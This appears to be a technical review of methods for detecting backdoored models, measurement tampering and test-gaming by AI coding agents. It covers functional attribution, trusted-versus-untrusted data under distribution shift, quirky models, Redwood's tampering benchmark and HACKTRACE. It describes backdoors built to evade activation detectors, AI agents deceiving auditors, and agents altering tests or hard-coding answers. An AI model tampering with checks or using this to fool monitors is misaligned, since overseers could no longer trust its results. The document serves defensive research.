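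The method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records how each change affects the loss on the model's original answer. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. Suppose the losses on a trusted picture of a plane after four changes are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. If the losses on a new picture are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, their correlation with the trusted picture's losses is almost 1. A picture with a trigger might have losses of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, for a correlation of only about 0.1. The method treats an input as anomalous if its average correlation with the trusted set is low.

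In theory, a backdoor must not disturb normal behavior, or ordinary tests would expose it, so it should depend mostly on parameter changes that barely affect normal inputs. In a network small enough for the full calculation, 208 directions in parameter space accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of clean inputs, compared with 1,605 for inputs with a trigger. It is unclear whether large models follow the same pattern.

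On image models with 5% poisoned training data, the method had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven other defenses. The rating combines the fall in the trigger's success with any loss of accuracy, and a defense that does nothing scores 0.5. At 0.1% poisoning, the method's rating was only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the threshold that gave the best rating for each attack, which a real defender couldn't know.

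Letting the method also compare the new, untrusted inputs with each other raised the average rating from 0.93 to 0.97, probably in part because inputs with the same trigger form a cluster.

The language-model tests used backdoors that made the model give a fixed hostile reply. The table shows AUROC for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, next to the best of four activation-based detectors.

| Backdoor | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
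|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A model trained to hide its backdoor from activation detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The second trigger is a fact that the model has to infer from the text, so it is a better stand-in for subtle misbehavior than a fixed tag. But the tests included only inputs on which the backdoor worked as intended, and the largest language model tested had 8 billion parameters.

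The method tolerates some contamination of its trusted set, unlike most of the defenses that Zeng and colleagues tested. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the new inputs, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. A different trigger in the trusted set had almost no effect. A version that compares each input with one class at a time reached an AUROC of 0.988 with just 50 trusted images.

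Speed is a bigger obstacle. The method takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 seconds on the larger model, while detectors based on activations take about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. It is more practical as a second check on inputs that a faster detector has already flagged. Using it to clean a training set would be slower still, and the experiments didn't test that use. Their trusted examples were ones the model had not trained on, whereas a model may have memorized some of its training examples.

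The method also perfectly separated Alice's questions from Bob's in a quirky model trained on addition, even though the trusted and new questions were equally difficult. A slightly modified version can detect images from unfamiliar data sets, with an AUROC of about 0.9 when they are very different from the training images. This is useful if every unfamiliar input should be checked, but it also means the method can flag a harmless input just because the trusted set contains nothing like it.

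## When ordinary untrusted examples differ from the trusted ones

If a developer's trusted set contains mostly solutions to easy programming tasks, an honest solution to a hard task may look unfamiliar, just as a tampered one does, because the trusted set contains little or nothing like it. Comparing the trusted set with the untrusted pool can then give a badly wrong ranking.

### The ratio with two normal distributions

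Write hT for the density of normal examples in the trusted set and hU for the density of normal examples in the pool. The density of the whole pool is hX = (1 − π)hU + πh1, so

hX/hT = (1 − π) · hU/hT + π · h1/hT.

If there is no shift, hU equals hT, so the first term is the constant 1 − π and doesn't affect the order. A shift makes the first term vary between kinds of example. Because this term has the larger weight when anomalies are rare, a moderate shift can outweigh strong evidence of tampering.

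Suppose solutions fall into three cells. Solutions that edit the test file are "suspect", though honest programmers sometimes edit it too. The rest are "easy" or "hard", depending on the task. All the tampering is in the suspect cell, and π is 5%.

| | Easy | Hard | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted solutions | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Honest solutions in the pool | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Tampered solutions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
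| Pool | 0.57 | 0.361 | 0.069 |
| Pool divided by trusted | 0.59 | 18.05 | 3.45 |
| Pool divided by honest solutions in the pool | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.45 |

The developer wants the ratio in the last row, which would give an AUROC of 0.99. The ratio she can calculate, in the row above, ranks every hard honest solution ahead of the tampering and has an AUROC of 0.61.

She would do better to ignore the pool. A low-density detector fitted to the trusted set has an AUROC of 0.80. It gives hard and suspect solutions the same score because each makes up 2% of that set. More data doesn't help the comparison, since it only makes the wrong ranking more precise.

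The shift also makes the threshold and the estimate of π unreliable. A detector that flags only the hard cell has a false alarm rate of 2% on trusted solutions and 38% on honest solutions in the pool. The smallest ratio is 0.59, so estimating π from that ratio would imply that at least 41% of the pool is tampered with. Even if there were no tampering, the same method would give a figure of at least 37.5%.

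The ranking is correct if tampering is common enough. In this example, the suspect cell ranks above the hard cell once π exceeds about 26%.

The unlabeled data alone can't show that a shift caused the difference. The same pool could arise without a shift if 41% of the solutions were tampered with, most of them in the hard cell. Every remedy therefore needs more information or another assumption.

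### Widening the trusted set

The most direct remedy is to verify some hard solutions and add them to the trusted set. The set doesn't have to match the pool exactly for the suspect cell to rank first. If it has 1,000 solutions, 20 of them hard, adding about 85 verified hard ones is enough.

This assumes that someone can verify some solutions to hard tasks, and that those resemble the ones she can't verify. If she can check only short solutions, the hard solutions she verifies will still differ in length from the ones she can't.

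### Reweighting the trusted examples

If the developer knows how the honest solutions differ from the trusted ones, she can correct for the difference without verifying more solutions. She weights each trusted solution by hU/hT, which is 0.625 for easy solutions, 19 for hard ones and 1 for suspect ones. The weighted trusted set then has the same proportions of each type as the honest solutions in the pool, so the comparison works again.

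She has to get these weights from something that tampering doesn't affect, such as a record of how many hard tasks the model received. If she compared the trusted set with the pool instead, she would get weights of 0.59, 18.05 and 3.45, and the weighted trusted set would match the whole pool, including the tampered examples. The ratio would then be 1 everywhere and the AUROC would be 0.5.

Reweighting also uses the data inefficiently. The 20 hard solutions in a trusted set of 1,000 now carry 38% of the total weight, so one unusual solution among them has a large effect on the result. The effective sample size is about 130, meaning that the 1,000 weighted solutions are about as informative as 130 unweighted ones.

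### PU learning under a shift

Several recent methods estimate the weights from data, with some help from labels. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) starts from two unlabeled sets that contain the same two classes in different, known proportions. PU learning is the special case in which one set contains only one class. To get a classifier that works on a new distribution, the method uses two large sets of this kind from an old distribution and two small ones from the new distribution.

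The method gives each example two weights, one that applies if the example is positive and one if it is negative. This lets it distinguish a change in honest solutions from the presence of tampered ones. Because the labels are unknown, it estimates each class's weighted loss by subtraction, as PU learning does.

Weights can become enormous where the old data are sparse, so Kumagai and colleagues replace the ratio p_new/p_old with

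p_new / (α · p_new + (1 − α) · p_old),

which can never exceed 1/α. If the developer used this formula with α = 0.1, the weight of a hard solution would fall from 19 to about 6.8. That corrects only part of the shift, but the suspect cell would still come first, with a ratio of 2.7 against 2.1 for the hard cell.

They tested the method on seven tasks, with 5,000 examples from the old distribution and 100 to 300 from the new one. The table shows the average accuracy on four of these tasks. In a range shift, some kinds of input appear only in the new data or only in the old. In a relation shift, the same input can have different labels in the old and new data.

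| Data | Old data only | New data only | Both, unweighted | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, range shift | 58.8% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, range shift | 82.6% | 69.3% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, relation shift | 66.7% | 68.6% | 70.8% | 71.3% |
| Diabetes survey | 71.2% | 63.0% | 71.2% | 70.9% |

The weighted method was best or statistically tied for best in six of the seven tasks. But its advantage over the unweighted combination was small, ranging from −0.3 to 2.9 percentage points. On the digits, having any data from the new distribution mattered far more than the weights.

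A second experiment used only 20 to 200 new examples, all with correct labels. Accuracy rose on all seven tasks, from 74.8% to 82.4% on the digits. This is fairly good evidence for widening the trusted set when possible, since a few verified examples helped more than a larger number of unverified ones.

The method requires either two batches of hard solutions with known, different shares of tampering or some verified hard solutions, and the developer may not have either. The classes were also equally common in the test data, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method detects rare tampering.

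*Positive-unlabeled AUC Maximization under Covariate Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier method that instead assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. A trusted set and a pool do not satisfy this assumption, because every trusted solution in the suspect cell is honest, compared with about 28% of the pool solutions there. The assumption could hold between a pool of easy tasks and a pool of hard tasks if a given kind of solution was equally likely to be tampered with in both.

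*Importance-weighted Positive-unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) doesn't assume a particular type of shift, which is generally hard to identify. *AUC Maximization under Positive Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2024) covers the opposite case, in which the common class stays the same and the rare one changes. That would fit a bank whose customers behave as before while thieves use new methods, but it doesn't help when honest solutions change.

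A narrow trusted set can also be viewed as a biased sample of the normal class. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) corrects such a bias using a confidence score for each labeled example, which is the probability that an example with those features belongs to the labeled class (here, the normal class). It weights each labeled example by its confidence divided by its chance of being labeled, so kinds that are almost certainly normal but rarely labeled count most.

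In the three-cell example, the confidence is 1 for easy and hard solutions and 0.28 for suspect ones. Multiplying the misleading weights of 0.59, 18.05 and 3.45 by these scores gives 0.59, 18.05 and 0.95, which are the correct weights apart from a common factor. The theoretically best ranking stays the same as long as the scores are in the right order, so they don't have to be accurate probabilities.

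Such scores can come from a vote among several annotators or from an existing risk model. But a developer who already knows that suspect solutions are less likely to be honest knows much of what she wants to find out. The method would mainly help her extend that knowledge to solutions without scores.

### Features that ignore difficulty

The developer could also describe solutions by features that don't depend on difficulty, instead of correcting the data. If she records only whether a solution edits the test file, the easy and hard cells merge. The trusted shares become 0.98 and 0.02, the pool shares become 0.931 and 0.069, and the pool-to-trusted ratios are 0.95 and 3.45. This restores the AUROC of 0.99 without any verified hard solutions.

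This assumes that difficulty and tampering affect different features and that she knows which features each affects. If she chose a feature that merges the hard and suspect cells, such as whether a solution is unusually long, she couldn't distinguish honest work on hard problems from tampering.

Programs can also search for such features automatically, usually by looking for features that have the same distribution in both data sets. This is risky for a detector, because tampering also makes the pool differ from the trusted set, and a search that removes every difference would remove the evidence of tampering. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* warns that methods for adapting to a shift may discard the information needed to detect it.

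That paper aims to find the shifted examples, such as AI-generated images among photographs. Its method starts with the pool images farthest from the labeled ones, then repeatedly adds images that are close to those already found and far from the labeled set. This makes sense if the goal is to find everything that has changed, but it would probably collect hard honest solutions along with the tampered ones from the developer's pool.

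### Inside and outside the trusted range

Reweighting can correct for kinds of example that are rare in the trusted set, but not for kinds that are missing. If the developer had no hard solutions at all, hT would be zero in the hard cell and no weight could make up for it. The method with confidence scores has the same limit, because it assumes that every kind of example in the labeled class has some chance of being labeled.

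The developer can check detection inside the trusted range by holding back some trusted examples, including a few hard ones, and measuring how often the detector flags them. Outside that range, she is relying on the detector to generalize, and she can't use the held-back examples to test whether it does.

AUROC can hide false alarms on ordinary examples that differ from the trusted ones. Suppose easy honest solutions get anomaly scores from 0 to 3, hard honest ones from 5 to 7, and hard tampered ones from 8 to 10. The AUROC on hard solutions is a perfect 1.0, but a threshold of 3, the highest score in the trusted set, flags every hard solution, including the honest ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* acknowledges that choosing a threshold may be difficult when the detector has learned only from easy examples.

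### Quirky language models

The quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob, provide the most direct test of generalization from easy to hard examples. Each model handles one kind of question. One is asked whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and Bob's rule depends on whether the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. The trusted set comes from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test set from the hardest quarter.

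In the original experiments, detectors had an average AUROC of up to 0.95. But every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without "Alice".

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, made the task harder by using many names. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), a fuller account of this work, uses 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for Bob's rule. The trusted questions use four names from the first group, and the test questions use the other twelve along with twelve from the second group. With one type of detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names raised the AUROC only on modular addition. On the other data sets it stayed the same or fell, often by a lot.

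### Online and offline detectors

An online detector learns only from the trusted questions and scores each new question as it arrives. The main online detector in these experiments uses Mahalanobis distance, the adjusted distance from the trusted average used in the original experiments, but computes it directly from the activations. Johnston and colleagues associate this setting with high stakes, where a developer has to catch anomalous behavior the first time it happens.

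An offline detector also has the unlabeled test questions. It knows which questions are trusted and which are not, but not which are anomalous. This suits a developer who can collect a model's outputs for a while before she looks for problems. The experiments compared three offline scores:

- **Quantum entropy** is SPECTRE's score, which gives extra weight to the directions of greatest excess variance. This version rescales the test activations by the covariance of the trusted ones instead of a robust estimate.
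- **The likelihood ratio** fits one normal distribution to the trusted activations and another to the test activations, then divides one density by the other. It is a simple version of hX/hT.
- **The mixture** starts from the same two distributions. It repeatedly estimates how likely each test question is to belong to each one and refits both.

With Mistral, quantum entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.936 offline, and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.871 online. The 2025 paper reports 0.816 for the online detector, so the unlabeled questions improved AUROC by between 0.065 and 0.12, depending on which online figure is used. The likelihood ratio averaged 0.828 and the mixture 0.778.

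The table shows results by data set. The likelihood-ratio figures come from a single layer of the network, and the others combine several layers.

| Questions | Llama, Mahalanobis (online) | Llama, quantum entropy | Mistral, quantum entropy | Mistral, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of arithmetic | 0.964 to 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.517 | 0.622 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
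| Population of a city | 0.491 | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0.955 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.541 | 0.789 | 0.975 | 0.806 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.532 | 0.571 | 0.814 | 0.501 |
| Science questions | 0.365 | 0.386 | 0.637 | 0.396 |

The averages exaggerate the differences between the offline scores. When both methods used a single layer, quantum entropy still beat the likelihood ratio on all nine data sets, but by about 0.06 on average instead of 0.11. The mixture has no results for two data sets on which the likelihood ratio scored 1.000. On the seven data sets with results for both, the mixture and the likelihood ratio never differed by more than 0.016 at the layer used in the table, so refitting the distributions apparently made little difference.

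Quantum entropy may be ahead because it concentrates on one direction, while the likelihood ratio responds to every difference between easy and hard questions. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population questions. In a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob from Alice, and the second direction separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones. In that layer, the shift from easy to hard questions would have little effect on a score based on the first direction.

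### Why Llama did worse

Quantum entropy averaged only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. This is the closest thing to a replication of the Mistral result, because EleutherAI had planned to hold out the Llama models for testing.

The drop is smaller than it looks. The average covers ten data sets, but on three of them (the hemisphere, implication and science questions) Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so a detector should find no anomaly there. Without those three, the average is about 0.90.

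The population questions are more worrying because Llama did learn Bob's rule for them, yet the AUROC was 0.538, compared with 1.000 for Mistral. A developer with no labeled anomalies could not tell which of these two situations she was in.

Trying a second detector may not help much, because most detectors failed on the same data sets. Across data sets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector and a detector based on nearby examples had a correlation of 0.97.

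EleutherAI also tested detectors that estimate how much the model's answer would change if part of the network produced its average output. These correlated less with the other detectors (0.60). On the implication questions with Mistral, one of them scored 0.957, compared with 0.513 for the same type of score applied to activations. On sentiment, it scored lower than the activation version, 0.432 against 0.658. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

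### Names, labels and a single faulty rule

Using more names makes the leak harder to exploit but may not remove it. The model has to identify a name's group before it can choose a rule, and a detector may respond to that identification instead of the faulty reasoning.

Two results support this. Quantum entropy on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.926 even when Bob's rule gave the right answer, compared with 0.964 when it gave a wrong one. It also had an AUROC of 1.000 on modular addition, which Johnston and colleagues list among the tasks where Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule. The first result is compatible with detecting an unusual mechanism, since Bob's rule is faulty even when its answer is right. The second is harder to explain that way. A model that tampers with tests may have no internal signal as clear as the one produced by a group of names.

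The labels also shifted far more than Johnston and colleagues intended. Over 99% of the correct answers were "true" for the trusted science questions, and over 99% were "false" in the test set. A detector could flag Alice's test questions as anomalous just because of their answers, which may be why every score in that row is so low. But imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the population questions were just as imbalanced for Alice, and quantum entropy still separated them perfectly with Mistral.

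The design of the test also favors offline detectors by making the anomalies similar. All of Bob's answers to one kind of question come from the same rule, so the anomalies form a group. EleutherAI points out that offline detection might have no advantage if a model could go wrong in so many ways that each anomaly was of a new type.

Anomalies in the test set were also not rare, and in the three-cell example that alone would make the ratio work well. If half the pool were tampered with, the ratio would be 25.5 for suspect solutions and 9.5 for hard ones, and the AUROC would rise from 0.61 to 0.99. Quantum entropy probably depends on the anomaly share too, because a separate group adds about five times as much variance when it makes up 50% of the examples as when it makes up 5%.

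Finally, every test question was hard. A detector that gives all hard questions high scores is not penalized for it, because it raises Alice's and Bob's scores together. A real pool would contain both easy and hard examples, and such a detector would rank honest answers to hard questions above anomalous answers to easy ones.

### Later tests

Johnston and colleagues suggest that simple detectors may work as weak detectors, which could be useful when stakes are low, but consider them too inconsistent for high-stakes use without better methods and tests.

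*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports the clearest later result on a quirky model, a perfect separation of Alice from Bob on addition, but the trusted and test questions did not differ in difficulty. The result was also offline, because the method compared the new questions with each other as well as with the trusted set. Quantum entropy had already scored 1.000 on addition for both Mistral and Llama with harder test questions. Llama's population questions would be a more informative test, because the model follows Bob's rule there and the activation-based detectors barely beat chance.

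## Detecting measurement tampering with a trusted and an untrusted set

A quirky model gives one answer to each question, so a detector has little to use besides the model's activations. A developer checking code often has several test results for each program, and tampering has to get past all of them. In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, built the first direct test of whether detectors can use this extra information. Most of their methods are simple, as Erik Jenner later pointed out, and newer work on coding agents has gone further.

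### Real and fake positives

Each example in the benchmark has a text that describes what happened, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true outcome that the detector never sees in training. An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. Both terms describe the example rather than the detector's output, so a fake positive is different from a false alarm.

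In the trusted set, the measurements always match the outcome. The untrusted set is harder and also contains unlabeled fake positives, which are examples where every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur. When the outcome occurs, the measurements are almost always positive, so the developer only has to worry about examples where every measurement is positive. The benchmark therefore computes AUROC only on fake positives and real positives.

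Roger and colleagues first train a language model to predict the measurements from the text. They expect that a model must infer what happened, including any tampering, to predict them well. Most of their detectors are probes, simple linear classifiers trained on this model's activations.

### Four data sets

The first data set consists of short Python programs about a vault containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and then three print statements report the vault's shine, its hardness and a description of its contents. In one fake positive, the protector adds a hard rock and overwrites the functions that report shine and contents, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond after the robber takes it. The trusted programs use 29 simple kinds of action that never make all three measurements falsely indicate a diamond, and the untrusted pool adds 76 harder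 ones.

For the second, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and plans either to earn it or to deceive the auditor. GPT-4 then predicted what the auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records. It also supplied the true outcome, so the labels contain its mistakes. The trusted stories use simple language. The pool includes honest plans that sound like tampering, such as making money by hacking.

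The third, called text properties, is very artificial. Each example has a text and a list of conditional instructions for rewriting it. The last instruction is to add joy, predictions and a reference to a movie, and the three measurements check whether the rewritten text contains them. The outcome is whether the last instruction's condition was met, but other instructions can produce similar changes.

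The fourth dataset consists of programs with five to ten tests each, and the outcome is whether the program is correct. An incorrect program can pass tests, as when a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first one passes 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The trusted programs have at most four lines.

| Data | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives in the pool | Fakes among pool examples that pass every check |
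|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 25,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 20% |
| Stories | 3,825 | about 420 | 15% | 45% |
| Text properties | 5,313 | about 1,330 | 3% | 9% |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | about 11,400 | 5% | 11% |

The last column is the anomaly share π for a developer who looks only at examples that pass. It is far higher than the 1.2% in the filtered Countdown-Code data, and this higher share makes some of the methods below easier to use.

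### Training on the measurements

The simplest baseline trains a model on the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements are positive, which on those examples is the same as predicting the outcome. The baseline relies on the model learning to recognize the outcome and continuing to do so on harder examples. But "the diamond is in the vault" and "the measurements indicate a diamond" have the same label on every trusted example, so nothing in the training data favors the first over the second. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later used the benchmark to test their own method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*.

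A second baseline trains on the pool as well and uses the predictor's confidence as the score. This works if the predictor's confidence is lower for positive results that depend on tampering.

A variant of the first baseline freezes the trained predictor and trains only a probe on the trusted set. The probe can use anything the predictor has learned about the harder examples, but its training labels are as ambiguous as the first baseline's.

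### Comparing trusted and untrusted positives

"Dirtiness" probing compares a reference sample with a pool, using only examples whose measurements are all positive. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones, and treats those that look most untrusted as fakes. It excludes examples with a negative measurement because they look unusual for reasons unrelated to successful tampering.

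Real positives in the pool are also harder than the trusted ones, so this method faces the shift described in the previous section. Roger and colleagues assume that fakes will look even stranger than hard real positives. They also use the predictor's activations at the point where it predicts whether all the measurements are positive, hoping that these mainly reflect differences relevant to the measurements rather than differences in style or length.

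### Using failed attempts

Suppose the protector in the vault example overwrites the functions for shine and contents but forgets to add the hard rock. When the robber takes the diamond, the shine and contents measurements are positive but the hardness measurement is negative, so the developer can see that something is wrong without knowing where the diamond is.

Probing for evidence of tampering uses these contradictions as labels. It trains a probe to separate the trusted set from pool examples with inconsistent measurements, and leaves out the rest of the pool. In the diamond data, 15% of the pool is inconsistent, which gives 3,000 examples of partial tampering. The probe then scores the examples that pass every check.

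Training with this method never mislabels a real positive as a fake, because the probe is not trained on real positives or fakes from the untrusted pool. The method does assume that complete tampering resembles partial tampering in the predictor's internal representations, and that honest examples rarely give inconsistent measurements.

### Removing the measurement signal

Concept erasure tries to remove the ambiguity in the trusted labels. It averages the predictor's activations separately over pool examples that pass every check and over those that don't, then removes the direction between the two averages from all the activations. It then trains a probe on the trusted set using the edited activations.

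Suppose two numbers describe each example. The first is 1 if the outcome occurred, and the second is 1 if all the measurements are positive. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive is (0, 1), and a failing example is (0, 0). If 20% of the passing examples are fake, the average passing example is (0.8, 1), so erasure removes that direction. This leaves each example with its first number minus 0.8 times its second, up to a scale factor.

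Real positives now have the value 0.2, failures 0 and fakes −0.8, so a probe that learns to rank trusted positives above trusted failures will rank fakes lowest. But the probe has to learn from a gap of only 0.2, which equals the share of fakes. If that share were 1%, the gap would be 0.01 and ordinary variation would probably hide it, so erasure should work best when fakes are common.

The last technique, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the whole model. It keeps training the individual measurement predictions on all the data, but trains the combined prediction, "all measurements are positive", only on the trusted set and on pool examples with at least one negative measurement. The combined prediction is therefore never trained on successful tampering. Roger and colleagues hope that it will depend on the outcome, which trusted positives and real positives in the pool share. This assumes that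 the model represents the outcome in one place and uses that representation to predict all the measurements.

### Results on the benchmark

The table lists the techniques that did better than the two simple baselines on each data set. The ceiling is the performance of a probe trained with the true outcomes, which a developer would not have.

| Data | Better than the simple baselines | Distance from the ceiling |
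|---|---|---|
| Diamond | evidence of tampering, dirtiness, erasure, exclusion | at most 0.07 for the best |
| Stories | evidence of tampering (best), dirtiness, erasure | large, with a ceiling near 1 |
| Text properties | evidence of tampering (best), dirtiness | large |
| Function correctness | none | large |

On the diamond data, probing for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how good these results are. They describe every technique as well below the ceiling in their discussion of the results, but list four as close to it in their summary table. Redwood's summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, gives the less favorable assessment. Since no AUROC can exceed 1, the best technique was at most 0.07 below the ceiling. Reaching a ceiling near 1 would still be a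 considerable improvement, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 puts about one pair in 14 in the wrong order.

The diamond test was also somewhat easier than real use. Roger and colleagues removed validation examples in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it, so a detector could do well by recognizing tampering instead of the missing diamond. They argue that either kind of detector can remove the incentive to tamper, which is reasonable for training a model. But a detector that recognizes only tampering would be a problem for a developer who wants to know which results are real.

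Two further checks were more encouraging. The techniques did about as well on programs with kinds of action absent from the training data. They also did about as well when Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and many common words with random letters. This suggests that the detectors did not depend on recognizing familiar code, though it may also mean that they relied on patterns in how the programs were generated.

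Because the trusted stories were ambiguous, a probe trained only on them had an AUROC well below 0.5, so it tended to rank deceptive plans as more likely to succeed than real successes. Flipping the ranking would have helped, but a developer without true labels would not have known to do that.

### The share of fakes and the threshold

Roger and colleagues varied the shares of fake and real positives in the diamond data. The dirtiness and evidence probes stayed accurate throughout, but erasure beat both when fakes were common relative to real positives, as we would expect from the two-number example. Because a developer doesn't know these shares, Roger and colleagues recommend using techniques that work over the whole range or combining erasure with the evidence probe.

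They also looked for a threshold that would miss 5% of the fakes. Without true labels, they fitted two normal distributions to the scores of the examples that passed every check and treated the lower distribution as the fakes. The resulting thresholds missed 3.8% of the fakes with the evidence probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe, so both were slightly stricter than intended.

A strict threshold discards many real positives. If the scores of real and fake positives followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.93 and a miss rate of 3.8% would imply a false alarm rate of about 38%. In a pool with the diamond data's proportions, removing the flagged examples would reduce the fakes' share of positives from 20% to about 1.5%. That many false alarms is acceptable when cleaning training data, as with the poisoned images earlier, but creates a lot of work if a person has to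 review every alarm.

The fit worked because the diamond scores formed two fairly clear groups. Roger and colleagues warn that real data may contain several kinds of tampering and several kinds of honest work, each with its own cluster of scores. A fit with two distributions could then misplace the boundary between tampering and honest work.

### Why tampering might be easier to find than other anomalies

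Roger and colleagues give two reasons to expect that tampering has a structure that detectors can use. First, failed tampering tends to leave contradictions. If two cameras watch the vault and an AI hacks only one of them, the hacked camera shows a diamond and the other shows an empty vault. If the AI instead tries honestly to protect the diamond and fails, both cameras show that it is gone.

The second reason is that honest measurements agree because they have a common cause. For example, two cameras both show a diamond because a diamond is there. An AI that tampers with both cameras has to make them agree some other way. This is a version of the idea behind Christiano's mechanistic anomaly detection.

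To make the second reason more precise, they imagine an analyst who understands only how the predictor works on trusted examples. The analyst follows the predictor's calculation for the first measurement. On a real positive, the calculation goes through the part that represents a diamond in the vault, so the analyst can guess that the other measurements will be positive too. On a fake positive, the first measurement is positive for an unfamiliar reason, so the analyst has no basis for guessing the others.

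Both arguments require measurements with more than one bit of information. A list of individual test results can be inconsistent, as can a video with many details that have to fit together, but a test suite that reports only "all passed" cannot. Roger and colleagues argue in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* that detecting measurement tampering is more likely to be solvable than the general problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one.

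A reviewer of Redwood's summary objects that nobody can build measurements that are both robust and redundant for most of the important tasks people will want advanced AI to do. Roger and colleagues accept part of this. They expect the approach to work for concrete, short-term outcomes, such as whether a power plant is really generating electricity. They don't expect it to work for tasks like alignment research if people can recognize the value of that work only much later.

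They also concede that some tampering may fail without leaving a trace. If outsiders attack the cameras while the AI defends them, a contradiction shows that somebody tampered but not who. The common-cause argument could also fail, because a model might represent the same outcome differently on easy and hard examples.

The experiments give the common-cause argument little support. Exclusion fine-tuning, the technique based on it, helped only on the diamond data. A simpler version without the extra training on individual measurements scored 0.90 there, compared with 0.89 for the full technique. Roger and colleagues conclude that the argument probably doesn't explain the good result.

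### When contradictions have innocent causes

Two of the data sets do not contain clear traces of failed tampering. In the function data, 45% of the pool passes some tests and fails others, mostly because the programs have ordinary bugs. A probe trained to separate these examples from the trusted set learns to recognize unfinished or careless code. None of the more advanced techniques beat the simplest baselines on this data.

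This fits the argument, but it is a poor test. The measurement predictor itself had an AUROC of only about 0.8 on the function data, compared with more than 0.9 on the diamond data and the stories. Roger and colleagues consider this the main reason for the low scores, since a detector can't extract information that the predictor hasn't learned.

The text data fits the argument less well. Its measurements also disagree by chance, since a rewritten text may happen to lack a movie reference, yet probing for evidence of tampering was the best technique there. Inconsistent examples may still resemble fakes for another reason, such as having more instructions that imitate the last one. The four data sets differ in too many ways to show how much of the success comes from failed tampering.

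In a variant of the stories, Roger and colleagues added a section to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent and whether there would be evidence of tampering. This made the evidence probe fail. Its training labels fit both "someone tampered" and "the auditor will notice", and the added section made the second much easier to learn. A probe that learns the second treats a successful deception as safe, because the auditor won't notice it.

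Training the whole model to predict evidence of tampering, without first training it on the measurements, raised the AUROC to between 0.9 and 0.95 in some versions. The added section is unrealistic, but the failure could matter for a capable model that plans around what its overseers will notice.

### Attempts and successes in coding agents

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a related choice of labels on much more realistic data. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They prompted the model to make the tests pass by any means necessary. In one version of the task it could edit the tests, and in the other it could change only its solution.

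Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each final program or test file contained a shortcut, such as an altered test or a hard-coded answer. A human audit of 305 attempts agreed with the final labels 97% of the time. The detectors therefore learned from labeled data, unlike those in the Redwood benchmark. The experiment compares two ways of using such labels:

- **Attempt labels** count every shortcut as cheating, whether or not it worked.
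- **Success labels** count a shortcut as cheating only if the program passed the visible tests and failed a separate hidden set.

The table shows how well detectors trained on each kind of label ranked shortcut attempts above honest work when the model could edit the tests. Jiang and colleagues calculate AUROC separately for each problem and average the results, so a detector can't raise its score by recognizing which problems are hard.

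| Detector | Trained on attempts | Trained on successes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.246 |
| CodeBERT, a text classifier | 0.981 | 0.252 |
| Activations recorded while writing the code | 0.981 | 0.650 |
| Activations from rereading the finished files | 0.998 | 0.133 |

Most of the detectors trained on success labels did much worse than guessing. Only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in this part of the training data had succeeded, so those labels marked the other 97% as honest. In effect, the detectors had learned that an altered test usually means nothing is wrong. When the model could not edit the tests, 79% of its shortcuts in the training data succeeded, and the choice of labels mattered less.

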